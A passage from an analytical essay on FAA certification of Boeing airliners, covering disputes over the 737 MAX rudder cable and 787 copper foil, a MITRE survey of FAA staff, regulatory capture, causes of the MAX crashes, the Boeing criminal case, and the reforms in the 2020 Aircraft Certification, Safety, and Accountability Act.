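A safety concern about the paper then went to the Safety Review Process, an internal channel that removed the complainant's name. Collins sat on its oversight board with another engineer and two managers. The board appointed an expert panel of four engineers and two managers, many of whom had not taken part in the original argument. Both groups had to reach consensus, so the engineers could not outvote the managers.

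The panel reported on 13 January 2017. It recommended telling Boeing that the FAA did not yet have enough information to determine compliance, and it found two design changes practical. In the issue paper, the new engine was "expected" to fail as rarely as its predecessor, whose service history was "excellent", but the panel rejected this comparison because it thought the two engines were too different. The oversight board agreed with the panel.

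The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March, while the dispute was still open. On 30 June the directorate upheld the issue paper and told the board that it had met the board's intent by following existing rules, orders and procedures. But the board had asked whether the cable was safe enough. The board decided that the manager had not carried out its recommendations and sent the file to the deputy director of the Aircraft Certification Service for information.

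The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted at least 18 FAA officials who had disagreed with the decision. They were 13 engineers, one pilot and four managers from among the specialists, the panel and the board. House staff later called all 18 "technical experts", which is slightly wrong because four were managers, though the managers' inclusion arguably makes the dissent more impressive. The count does not include officials who agreed with the directorate.

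Collins says the panel found that the method of compliance broke the rules. The recommendation that DeFazio and Larsen quote is milder and says only that the FAA could not yet tell whether it did. Even if the milder account is right, the FAA had no good basis for finding the design compliant, because the manufacturer has to show compliance first.

The managers had some arguments on their side. The 737 had a long service record, and the Changed Product Rule allows exceptions for impracticality, which Boeing claimed. The FAA also certified the Airbus A320neo, which had a similar rudder control, according to the safety complaint. But the complainant said Airbus had agreed to switch to an electronic rudder control after certification. The FAA may therefore have treated Boeing more leniently than Airbus, though this comparison rests on an anonymous complaint. Neither MAX crash involved the rudder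 cable.

### Copper foil and the cost of refusal

More than half of the 787 is carbon-fiber composite, which does not conduct electricity well. Boeing put copper foil on part of each wing to spread the current and heat of a lightning strike and protect the fuel inside. In late 2018 it decided the foil was unnecessary and stopped using it. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA approved the change.

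On 22 February 2019 BASOO, the FAA's Boeing office, rejected the change because its experts thought it increased the risk of igniting the fuel. Boeing appealed, and the two sides met on 27 February. FAA management reversed the rejection on 1 March.

FAA specialists continued to object. In June, one wrote to colleagues that Boeing was "rushing the certification so they can deliver" airplanes. Another complained in a memo that managers were delegating the system safety assessment to Boeing because the FAA could not keep up with the delivery schedule. If the memo was right, the FAA had handed a disputed design to Boeing's own representatives, as it had with the batteries.

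An FAA official told House staff in confidence that he thought Boeing was gaming the system by counting on the pressure FAA managers face once production has started. If a manufacturer asks permission before building anything and is refused, it loses little more than some engineering work and the savings it had hoped for. Once it has built 40 sets of wings, a refusal may force it to scrap them and deliver airplanes late. The danger from lightning is the same in both cases, but an FAA manager who refuses after production has started may have to defend a loss of millions of dollars.

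Bahrami, by then the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with building before approval. He told House staff that "manufacturers can produce anything they want" but cannot deliver anything the FAA has not approved. Boeing had therefore taken a financial risk, and it delivered none of the altered airplanes before the approval. He was right that building the wings did not in itself put passengers at risk. But the manufacturer bears the financial risk only if FAA managers are willing to make it lose the money, and here they reversed the refusal within a week.

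There is little evidence about Boeing's motive, which may have been only to save money or keep production going. An impatient manufacturer could also create the same pressure by accident.

It is also unclear how much Bahrami knew. He told House staff in December 2019 that he had been completely unaware of the lightning issue until the committee raised it that November. According to DeFazio and Larsen, a Boeing official reportedly said at the February meeting that company employees had discussed it with the associate administrator for aviation safety, Bahrami's post. The Boeing official may have exaggerated, or Bahrami may have forgotten a brief conversation.

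Boeing argued that the wing was safe without the foil. Airliners often survive lightning, and a British Airways 787 once landed in India with more than 40 holes in its fuselage after a strike. But the specialists were worried about ignition in the fuel tanks. The FAA's special condition required Boeing to show that this was extremely improbable.

In October 2019 the FAA asked Boeing for a numerical assessment of the risk of a fuel tank explosion in every version of the 787 built so far, so that the agency could decide whether the airplanes needed corrective action. The FAA may have had good reasons for accepting the change in March, but the request suggests it did not yet have a figure for the overall risk.

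DeFazio and Larsen conceded that the foil and rudder cable decisions might both have reasonable explanations, and asked the FAA for them. The House report contains little about the managers' technical reasoning, so it shows more clearly that they overruled the specialists than whether they were wrong to do so.

### What FAA staff told MITRE

Bahrami's safety organization employed 7,147 people. After the second crash, the FAA commissioned MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, to assess how these employees viewed its commitment to safety. MITRE interviewed 17 executives and union leaders, then sent a survey to every employee and manager in November 2019 and received 1,814 replies. In January 2020 it held 25 focus groups in six locations with 93 people it had selected at random, all of them volunteers.

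The results, which appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Records*, included these:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry has an appropriate influence on safety decisions | 39% | 24% | 37% |
| Safety decisions follow the data, whatever the outside pressure | 30% | 22% | 49% |
| The FAA delegates certification work appropriately | 33% | 24% | 43% |
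| Senior managers give safety proper priority in decisions | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| My front-line manager hears me on safety, even when we disagree | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| I feel comfortable reporting a safety concern | 69% | 16% | 15% |

Employees mostly trusted their immediate managers. In the focus groups, they reserved their criticism for senior leaders, who they said gave in to industry. They described manufacturers appealing to senior officials or Congress when an engineer's decision threatened a deadline. One participant said that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". FAA specialists said something similar about the copper foil.

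Focus group participants also said that the FAA sometimes responded to pressure by replacing people, including some inside ODA units, with more accommodating ones. If that happened at Boeing, a representative who was considered too strict could have lost the role with the FAA's help. MITRE reported this as a perception and gave no names or cases.

Some managers disagreed. They thought certain technical staff followed the regulations too literally, had not adapted to the FAA's new role, and did not know the data behind a decision. Headquarters staff also had a better opinion of senior leaders than field staff did, particularly those in Seattle, where many of the FAA's dealings with Boeing took place. Both groups' complaints could be true, because an engineer who never hears the reason for a decision can easily suspect there was no good one.

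MITRE gave a margin of error of about two percentage points, which assumes that the 25 percent of staff who answered were like those who didn't. About 780 of the 1,814 respondents, or 43 percent, thought the FAA delegated badly. The true share among all staff could be anywhere from 11 percent, if none of the others agreed with them, to 86 percent, if all of them did.

The true figure is presumably well inside that range. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, but one focus group participant said some colleagues had stayed away because they were afraid to speak out. The favorable answers about front-line managers suggest the respondents were not simply people who disliked their employer. Even if they were a minority, 780 unhappy employees at a safety regulator would be a serious matter.

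More than half of the respondents worked in Flight Standards, a separate part of the safety organization that does not certify airplanes, while 373 said they worked in the Aircraft Certification Service. The certification staff had the least favorable opinions overall and the most direct experience with manufacturers.

MITRE asked what might prevent people in the organization from reporting safety concerns, and 49 percent of respondents chose from a list the belief that nobody would address the concerns. Many of them may have been talking about their colleagues. House staff misread the result and wrote that 49 percent of respondents did not report safety concerns for that reason.

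Steve Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator in August 2019, did not dispute the findings. Shepardson reported that Dickson called it "completely unacceptable" that some employees doubted the FAA took their safety concerns seriously. He promised a confidential reporting program. Congress later required a safety culture survey every year, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the new questionnaire the FAA developed.

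### Was the FAA captured?

*Regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves its industry instead of the public, can happen without bribery when officials depend on companies for information, come to share their outlook after years of working with them, or expect trouble from politicians if they refuse a request. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" on capture.

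When FAA managers decide in a company's favor, the company may be right. House staff accept that managers are entitled to overrule their specialists. Each specialist concentrates on one hazard, and if every specialist had a veto, the most cautious person on each subject would set the standard for the whole airplane. Specialists also make mistakes. Collins describes another dispute, over the temperature of the MAX's fuel tanks, in which all the specialists accepted Boeing's method and a review panel later concluded that they should not have.

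Capture becomes more plausible when managers repeatedly favor the company without answering the objection. The rudder cable case fits best. Two review groups, both including managers, had examined the cable, and the directorate replied that it had followed procedure. The foil case is weaker evidence because managers may have had a technical reason for their reversal, although the one-week turnaround after an appeal looks bad. In the battery case, managers could at least cite Boeing's other protections.

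Collins adds an example from his own work. In 2013 the FAA gave Boeing four years to make the fuel gauges on new 737s meet a rule written after a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA flight 800. When Boeing asked for more time, he drafted a refusal. His manager held the letter for several months until Boeing withdrew the request, and the FAA later granted a permanent exemption in return for some improvements. Collins thought this served Boeing's finances more than passenger safety.

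Collins also says that the FAA made Airbus change the electrical protection on the A320neo's fuel pumps before certification, while a manager let Boeing use a similar arrangement on the MAX. If this is right, the FAA was favoring Boeing in particular rather than the industry as a whole. He dates the change in management to shortly after 2001, several years before the ODA program began, so delegation cannot have been its only cause.

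House staff chose these cases because the managers had sided with Boeing. They did not count the disputes in which managers supported their engineers, so the cases don't show how often Boeing won. The FAA also sometimes acted against Boeing, including when it grounded the 787 and when it penalized the company in the 2015 settlement. Congress had urged the agency to work more closely with manufacturers, so some of what engineers saw as regulatory capture may have been the FAA doing what Congress asked.

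"Captured" is too broad a description of the FAA as a whole. BASOO rejected the foil change, the specialists refused to sign the rudder paper, and most employees felt that their immediate managers listened to them. The evidence of capture is stronger for senior management, and it suggests that Boeing had a good chance of winning if it took a dispute high enough.

Boeing's appeal over the copper foil overturned a refusal by FAA employees in a week. That success would have mattered to an authorized representative, whose refusal Boeing could also appeal to the FAA.

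## Did the lack of independence cause the crashes?

To blame the crashes on Boeing's hold over its authorized representatives, one has to show that the representatives were under pressure, that this pressure or the structure they worked in kept information about MCAS from the FAA, and that the FAA would have changed the airplane or the pilots' training if it had known. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

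Boeing's own survey and the two 787 cases it settled in 2021 are good evidence of pressure in the ODA unit. On the MAX, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found "signs of undue pressure" on representatives and said conflicting priorities might be the reason. Nobody has tied that pressure to a particular decision about MCAS.

Representatives also knew things about MCAS that they didn't tell the FAA. The structure of the delegation system explains their silence better than threats do, because no rule required them to report what they knew.

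Most of the disagreement is about what a better-informed FAA would have done.

### What the investigators and officials concluded

Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure made the broadest accusation, writing that design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots, and management failures at Boeing and the FAA had played "instrumental and causative roles" in the crashes. They listed representatives' conflicts of interest as one of five themes, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. They were more careful about the representatives, writing that the undisclosed information "could have enhanced the safety" of the airplane. They did not rank the five themes, and their report does not establish whether independent representatives would have prevented either crash.

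The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design. In his covering letter, Christopher Hart only asked whether poor communication was partly responsible for the failure to address how MCAS had changed from a "relatively benign system" to a "much more aggressive" one.

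The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process defended delegation in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, and that the FAA had acted appropriately in deciding which parts of the MAX to oversee directly. It rejected the term "self-certification", arguing that delegation under strict FAA oversight brings more qualified people to the job of checking an airplane. The committee also said the FAA could not keep up with new designs without either delegation or a large increase in technical staff.

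The committee acknowledged that commercial priorities could still conflict with safety inside an ODA unit. It asked the FAA and industry to address concerns about undue pressure, and asked the FAA to clarify when its specialists and the unit's representatives may talk directly. But it warned that systematically dismantling delegated authority would put the industry's safety record at risk.

These conclusions are weak evidence about what representatives withheld. The Special Committee described its work as "collaborative, not investigatory" and said its mandate was not to find fault. It interviewed FAA staff and a large panel of Boeing engineers, test pilots and safety specialists. MarketBeat's *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes* (2020) reports that investigating employees' emails was outside the committee's charter. Working this way, the committee could establish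 how the process was supposed to operate, but it was unlikely to discover a question about a faulty sensor that had never been shared outside Boeing.

Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said that the report "clearly dispels the narrative that our aviation certification system is broken", according to Ripon Advance. In FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*, he objected in particular to the idea that the system "must be completely rebuilt". He was arguing mainly about reform, and his argument is compatible with the view that delegation contributed to the crashes. AVweb's *Committee Finds Proper Process Followed In MAX Certification* reported that Steve Dickson, the FAA's administrator, also welcomed the findings. Creedy (2020), in *Bouquets and brickbats for Boeing special committee report*, described unimpressed lawmakers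 and angry relatives of the victims.

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. House staff replied that two crashes of a compliant airplane showed that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. If the design did meet the rules, a lack of independence may not explain its approval, because even a strict representative should have approved it.

However, the international reviewers weren't sure that the airplane met every rule. They thought MCAS and related functions might amount to a *stall identification system*, which makes a stall unmistakable to the pilots. FAA guidance does not accept such a system if a single failure can set it off by mistake, as one bad sensor could with MCAS. The reviewers asked the FAA to look into the question. A skeptical representative could have raised it before certification without going beyond the job of finding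 compliance.

### Four seconds to respond

FAA guidance is the strongest rival explanation, because it would have misled an independent engineer too. Under the guidance, test pilots wait before they correct a fault, often allowing one second to recognize it and three more to react. A test pilot knows which fault is coming, unlike an airline pilot on an ordinary flight, but manufacturers seem to have used the four seconds to predict how fast an airline crew would respond.

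MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds the stabilizer would move a little over one degree, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. At the same rate, the redesigned MCAS would need about nine seconds to use its full 2.5 degrees. A pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond, as Boeing's test pilot had in 2012, would have faced the full movement.

The international reviewers found no studies to support the FAA's figure. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The FAA's own studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, sometimes many minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only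 if it was shorter than one second.

The FAA and Boeing also expected an MCAS malfunction to look like a runaway stabilizer, a fault that pilots already train to handle. According to the Special Committee, FAA rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for combinations of mechanical and human failure. The crews who crashed faced several alarms at once.

Boeing still bears some responsibility despite the guidance, because it had a result from its own simulator that contradicted the assumption. The representatives' silence also matters, since they could have given the FAA a reason to doubt its own figure.

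### The rule on changed airplanes

The case for blaming the Changed Product Rule, which limits the review to whatever a manufacturer changes and any area the change affects, is weaker than it seems, because amending an old certificate is normal. The FAA had amended the 737's certificate 13 times, and the one for the Airbus A319, A320 and A321 had 43 amendments, by the Special Committee's count.

The problem was that the rule did not require engineers to examine how new parts depended on old ones. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but Boeing had not changed the sensors, and adding MCAS did not affect them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended extending certification to areas *affecting* a change, so that engineers would have to examine such dependence.

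MCAS was also easy to overlook in the application. Boeing listed 12 significant changes to the airplane, and MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions". Boeing did not identify it as subject to a newer rule requiring manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely use flight deck equipment, and nobody designed tests of how people would cope with it. FAA guidance on which changes need a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not treat new software or a new role for the pilots as substantial.

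A new type certificate for the 737 MAX would have brought the angle-of-attack sensors into the review. But MCAS was new and had to be certified either way, and its safety analysis was the natural place to examine what a faulty sensor reading would do. The rule that let Boeing amend the 737's existing certificate made the connection between the sensors and MCAS easier to miss, but an engineer who understood MCAS could still have found it.

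### What the FAA did with what it had

Dates reported by House staff, drawing on the National Transportation Safety Board, suggest that the FAA kept reviewing MCAS for longer than critics of delegation often imply. In April 2015 the FAA decided to keep the safety analysis for the stabilizer, which covered MCAS, and it delegated approval to Boeing only after accepting a revised version in December 2016. It kept the analysis for the flight-control computer, which also covered MCAS, until January 2017, when it rejected a draft because some information needed correcting, and let Boeing approve the final edits.

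FAA staff were therefore still responsible for both documents more than eight months after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The Special Committee took the late handover as a sign of several years of review. House staff saw fragmented oversight in the same history, and their argument was better because the FAA lacked the details it needed during those years. But this also means delegation was not the main reason the FAA missed the danger, since an FAA engineer who makes the finding personally can still get it wrong if the safety analysis leaves out the important facts.

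The FAA's response to the Lion Air crash is the closest thing to a test of what the agency would have done with better information. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, it issued an emergency directive warning that false readings from a single sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands. The directive ordered airlines to add the runaway stabilizer procedure to the flight manual. The FAA did not ground the MAX until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

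In 2018, the FAA knew about the fault and knew that 189 people had died, but it still relied on pilots to respond correctly. This makes it harder to believe that one bad simulator result would have changed the agency's decision in 2016. However, grounding the MAX in 2018 would have disrupted airlines around the world. In 2016 the airplane was not yet carrying passengers, and the FAA could have withheld a certificate until Boeing changed some software, though the delay would have annoyed Boeing and its customers.

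### The criminal case

Perhaps a few people outside the ODA unit simply deceived the FAA. This was more or less the government's theory in its criminal case against Boeing. On 7 January 2021, prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to drop the charge if it met certain terms for three years. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines.

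In a deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Seattle Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much training pilots needed. One of them, Mark Forkner, had asked the group in March 2016 to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual. That November, he found in a simulator that MCAS also operated at low speeds, and he messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. According to the agreement, the two pilots did not correct the group's understanding. The FAA's training report of July 2017 did not mention MCAS.

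According to the agreement, the misconduct was neither widespread nor facilitated by senior managers. If that account is complete, greater independence for the representatives might have made little difference, because Forkner was openly acting as Boeing's pilot when he dealt with the FAA. But the case concerned training and mostly did not address the design of MCAS, so it doesn't explain why MCAS relied on one sensor or why representatives who knew about the 10-second test did not report it. The FAA's own test pilots also knew about the redesign and could have told the training group.

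Prosecutors indicted Forkner in October 2021, and his lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat whom Boeing's engineers had not told about the changes. On 23 March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud. The verdict means that prosecutors failed to prove his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. It didn't cancel Boeing's admission, but a company may admit a lot to avoid a trial, so its account of what two former pilots intended is not very strong evidence against them.

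Judge Reed O'Connor made the clearest official statement about causation seven months later, in October 2022, when he found that the 346 people would not have died without Boeing's conspiracy. Relatives of the dead had asked him to recognize them as victims of the crime, which would give them rights in the case, and he sided with them over the Justice Department's opposition. He reasoned that if Boeing had been honest with the FAA, the agency would have required more rigorous training, and pilots in other countries would have received it too.

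O'Connor heard expert witnesses, but he was deciding who counted as a victim, not holding a full trial on the causes of the crashes. His reasoning is fairly persuasive for Lion Air, since a pilot who recognized the problem had saved the same airplane the day before. It is weaker for Ethiopian Airlines, whose crash came four months after the FAA's emergency directive. The international reviewers warned that if pilots cut electric power before bringing the stabilizer back, they might have to turn a hand wheel against considerable force, especially at high speed. Good training would have needed to cover this, but the FAA might not have thought to require it.

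The case against Boeing did not go to trial. In May 2024, prosecutors said that the company had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. O'Connor criticized this agreement for not holding Boeing to account, but he dismissed the case in November 2025 after concluding that he had no proper basis for refusing. The families asked an appeals court to overturn his decision.

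### If a representative had reported the 10-second test

If a representative had sent the FAA the 10-second result after the March 2016 redesign, the report would probably have gone through Boeing's advisors to BASOO, the FAA's Boeing office. Someone there could have connected the result to the stabilizer analysis, which the FAA had kept, and refused to accept the analysis until Boeing explained why four seconds was realistic. The FAA could also have written an issue paper, which it would have had to close before certifying the airplane.

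That engineer would have had the authority to act but little help. BASOO was thinly staffed, and the FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. Boeing could have replied that it was using the FAA's own figure and that pilots already knew how to handle a runaway stabilizer. If the engineer had persisted, Boeing could have appealed to FAA managers, who had sided with the company in other disputes.

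The Seattle Aircraft Evaluation Group would have been a better recipient, because its job included judging a manufacturer's assumptions about how crews respond. It had already resisted Boeing over training, and the result would have been a strong argument for simulator sessions. But a report to BASOO might not have reached the group, because the FAA's offices shared information poorly.

The FAA would most likely have demanded more tests. Slow responses from ordinary crews would have given it good grounds to insist on the second sensor, but quick responses from crews who knew what to expect might have satisfied it. The report would have given the agency a real chance to prevent the crashes, but nobody can say with confidence that the agency would have used that chance.

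### If a representative had reported the repeated activations

The FAA's test pilots, who were due to fly the redesigned software within weeks, would have been better able to assess the concern about repeated activation. The FAA had also initially kept 67 of the 129 flight-test plans for itself.

The FAA's pilots might still have agreed with Boeing's pilots that repeated MCAS activation was a nuisance. It was more dangerous when combined with a sensor that kept giving a false reading. The Special Committee describes flight tests with MCAS working and with it inoperative, but none in which it acted on false data. Without a reason to test that combination, the FAA's pilots would probably have asked only for smoother software.

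The report would have been much more alarming if it had included the question about a faulty sensor, which apparently came from the same engineer. An FAA test pilot who heard both concerns could have asked to see MCAS activate repeatedly on one bad reading. On its own, the concern about repeated activation makes a weaker case than the 10-second test, but perhaps a stronger one if the engineer could have discussed it freely with someone at the FAA.

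### How strong a causal claim does the record support?

Problems at the airlines cannot explain both crashes. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor to the Lion Air airplane the day before it crashed, and the FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt it. But the Ethiopian airplane had no known technical problems before its last flight. Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500, although his first officer had only 207. Both airplanes had a design that let one false sensor reading push the nose down repeatedly.

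The representatives' lack of independence did not create that design, and the record doesn't show that either crash would have been avoided if they had been independent. The record does support the view that the arrangement deprived the FAA of at least one good opportunity to find the danger, and so was a contributing cause in the sense that it raised the risk. The four-second guidance and the FAA's poor internal communication were contributing causes in the same sense, and the guidance may well have mattered more.

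Protecting representatives from threats would probably not have been enough, because those who knew about the 10-second test may have kept quiet without anyone threatening them. They also needed a duty to report such results and an easy way to reach FAA engineers. Those engineers needed time to read the reports and their managers' support when Boeing objected.

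## What did Congress change in the rules?

Congress was still pushing for more delegation 24 days before the Lion Air crash. The reauthorization act of 5 October 2018 required the FAA to "delegate fully" to a company every function in its procedures manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that a limit was needed for safety. If the FAA limited a function, it had to help the company regain full authority. These requirements, recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, came too late to affect the MAX's certification.

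Congress removed it two years later. While the MAX was grounded, lawmakers turned from streamlining certification to improving its oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. They passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law on 27 December 2020. The act kept the ODA program but changed how the FAA deals with the people in it.

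### Who chooses the representatives

Boeing used to appoint its own authorized representatives with little FAA involvement. Since 1 January 2022, anyone an aircraft designer selects for its ODA unit has needed the FAA's approval, and the FAA may not delegate that decision to the company. The company must apply and show that the person is qualified, and the FAA has 30 days to answer. The FAA can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason. The representative can appeal within the FAA but not to a court.

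The Act also required the FAA to review, within 18 months, the people already serving in the units of airliner manufacturers. For a unit of 1,500, the FAA would have to check more than 80 people a month.

The qualifications the FAA must consider are mostly technical skill and knowledge of the rules, along with a clean enforcement record and "good moral character". None concerns the candidate's other job at the company or whom the candidate reports to. An FAA official therefore has clearer grounds to reject an incompetent engineer than a competent one whose boss manages an airplane's schedule.

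The representative is still the company's employee. The U.S. Code requires every new unit member to be an employee, contractor or consultant of the ODA holder, or to work for one of its suppliers. Boeing still picks the candidates, pays them and decides on their promotions. The approval rules don't stop it from removing a representative from the unit because it finds them too strict, although other parts of the Act might help a representative who could prove that was the reason.

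### A line back to the FAA

Under the older system, a designated engineering representative (DER) had a contact at the FAA. The 2020 Act restored something similar at manufacturers of large airliners and their engines. The FAA must assign its own safety staff as advisers to the representatives who make findings of compliance. The advisers keep in regular touch with the representatives, make sure they know the agency's policies and accepted methods, and monitor their work.

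Another provision bars both the company and the FAA from prohibiting contact between representatives and FAA staff. Boeing had allowed representatives to call the FAA directly only on narrow technical questions, and required them to give the unit a summary afterwards. The new rule clearly ends the limit on topics, but it is less clear whether it ends the summary requirement, since requiring a summary doesn't prohibit the call.

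The engineer who asked about a faulty sensor in December 2015 could have put the question to someone outside Boeing if an adviser had been available. But the Act gives representatives the right to call the FAA without requiring them to, and an engineer whose colleagues say the software will shut itself down may see no reason to call.

The Act does not specify how many advisers the FAA must provide. If the FAA's two dozen engineers assigned to Boeing had shared the work, each would have advised more than 60 people. Congress authorized $27 million a year from 2021 to 2023 to recruit and keep technical staff for certification across the agency, but the money had to come from a separate appropriation.

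The FAA must also audit each ODA unit at least once every seven years. The MAX was certified about five years after Boeing applied, so an airliner could go from application to certification between two audits.

### The ban on interference

The 2020 Act made it unlawful for any supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a representative's work for the FAA, and a supervisor who does so is personally liable to a civil penalty. The ban covers the heads of airplane programs and other senior managers, whom representatives had named as a source of pressure in Boeing's 2016 survey. The 2015 settlement had barred only the top two officials of Boeing's ODA unit from advocating for the company.

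Congress defined interference in two ways. The first is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think were meant to improperly influence the representative. Boeing's own training material was broader, and also counted a lack of time and "shopping" for a more agreeable representative. A manager who politely sets an impossible deadline would probably not break this part of the law.

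The second form of interference is having other duties that conflict with work for the FAA. This could cover an engineer who both shows compliance for the company and finds compliance for the FAA, which was common at Boeing. However, such conflicts often come from the way a company assigns its staff, so the FAA might struggle to identify one supervisor who had committed "an act of interference".

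Representatives must promptly report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends the FAA the results and a description of any action the company took. The FAA should therefore learn about pressure that the company has already dealt with, which the FAA did not count as a problem in its 2016–17 interviews. But because the company investigates first, representatives who fear the consequences of reporting may be deterred. They can also call the FAA directly, since the company may not forbid it.

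Congress also addressed one commercial source of the pressure by barring manufacturers from offering customers rebates or other financial incentives tied to pilot training for a new airliner until the FAA has decided how much training pilots need. This rule would have made Boeing's promise to pay Southwest $1 million per airplane illegal.

### Limits on delegation

The FAA did not know all the assumptions behind important MCAS documents when it let Boeing approve them. Congress now bars the FAA from delegating a finding of compliance, or the review of a safety assessment, for a *critical system design feature* until the agency has checked any assumptions about how people will behave. A feature is critical if its failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. MCAS would have qualified, because Boeing's own safety assessment rated one MCAS failure as hazardous.

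An FAA engineer would therefore have had to examine the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds. Since this was the FAA's own figure, the engineer might well have accepted it. Congress separately required manufacturers to use realistic response times, based on test data or other technical evidence and on what human factors experts generally accept. That requirement takes effect only once the FAA issues regulations following an expert review.

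After checking the assumptions, the FAA can still delegate the rest of the work. It can also skip the check if it decides that the task is routine. An official who believed that MCAS was a small addition to speed trim might have considered the task routine.

### The duty to disclose

The limit on delegation works only if the FAA knows what a system does. U.S. Congress therefore required manufacturers to give the agency *safety critical information* about airliners, even where it has delegated the work. Much of the list reads like a description of MCAS:

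| What the manufacturer must disclose | The corresponding facts about MCAS |
|---|---|
| How a system that acts without a command from the crew works, and how it can fail | MCAS moved the stabilizer by itself, on the reading of one sensor |
| Any failure that the manufacturer expects or has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic | Boeing's engineers recorded a reaction slower than 10 seconds as "catastrophic" |
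| Handling that would break the rules without added software | The control column slackened in a wind-up turn |
| New information or design changes that would materially alter an earlier submission | Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016 |

A manufacturer that wants to amend an old certificate must also list all new and changed systems in one document at the start. For the MAX, Boeing had spread the description of MCAS across several documents.

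A company that knowingly withholds such information faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same amount Boeing would have owed Southwest for a single airplane. Several violations could cost more, but the penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying an airliner. It may also be hard to prove that a company acted knowingly when one group has a test result and another prepares the documents. At Boeing, even the MAX's chief project engineer said he had not known about the 10-second result.

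This provision places the duty to disclose on the manufacturer, so the four or more representatives who knew about that result would still not have been personally required to tell the FAA. They could have told an adviser without asking permission.

### Disputes inside the FAA

Because Boeing could appeal FAA engineers' decisions to their superiors, the Act also changed how the agency handles disputes. Managers can still overrule an engineer, but they must explain why. FAA certification staff, as well as companies, may now appeal a decision, and the associate administrator for aviation safety must give written reasons. Authorized representatives cannot appeal. Senior officials who talk privately with a company during its appeal must disclose the conversation.

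Congress also barred the FAA from rewarding its employees for meeting certification schedules or quotas. For each new type of airliner, the agency must form a team of specialists from different offices to advise on which findings it should make itself rather than delegate. The FAA must answer each recommendation in writing but does not have to follow it. Such a team might have noticed that the test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign but the training group did not.

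### Whistleblowers and safety management systems

The Act protects employees of manufacturers, their contractors and their suppliers from dismissal or other discrimination for reporting an alleged violation of aviation safety rules to their employer or the government. Congress included this protection in response to the fear of retaliation that Boeing's engineers had described.

However, the protection depends on an alleged violation. When an engineer raised a concern in 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly, Boeing's reviewers found "no real requirement violation". To be protected, an engineer who then took the concern to the FAA might have had to argue that the airplane broke a rule, when the worry was that it was dangerous.

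Congress also required airliner manufacturers to adopt a *safety management system*, a formal process for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. It must include a confidential way for employees to report concerns and a code of ethics that makes safety the company's highest priority. This was meant to stop colleagues from dismissing a concern without anyone following it up.

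The company runs the system and decides what to do about most reports. It must send the FAA a summary at least twice a year, and the FAA generally can't release this material to the public unless someone has removed the identifying details. Confidentiality may encourage people to speak up, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the system works.

### The expert panel

Section 103 of *H. R. 133*, the bill that contained the Act, required an outside panel to review every company that designs and builds airliners under the ODA program. The panel had to judge whether each company's safety culture and structure allowed it to make sound decisions for the FAA. House investigators had already described Boeing's failures on the MAX, but this review was to examine the company as it was after the crashes.

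The panel's 24 seats went to NASA, FAA staff, unions, airline safety staff, companies with ODA units, independent experts and a lawyer. If a majority agreed, the panel could enter a company's premises, interview its employees and read unredacted records.

A finding needed the support of 10 members, but a recommendation needed 18. Seven members could therefore block a recommendation, so the four representatives of ODA companies and the four airline employees could have done so together. Members could still publish dissenting views. The panel could not impose anything on a company. The FAA had to explain publicly why it rejected any recommendation. It could also limit or end a company's authorization after reading the report, but it already had that power.

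### How the FAA carried out the Act

The FAA had 30 days to convene the expert panel but didn't name the members until January 2023, almost two years late. Its rule on safety management systems was due in early 2023 but came out in April 2024.

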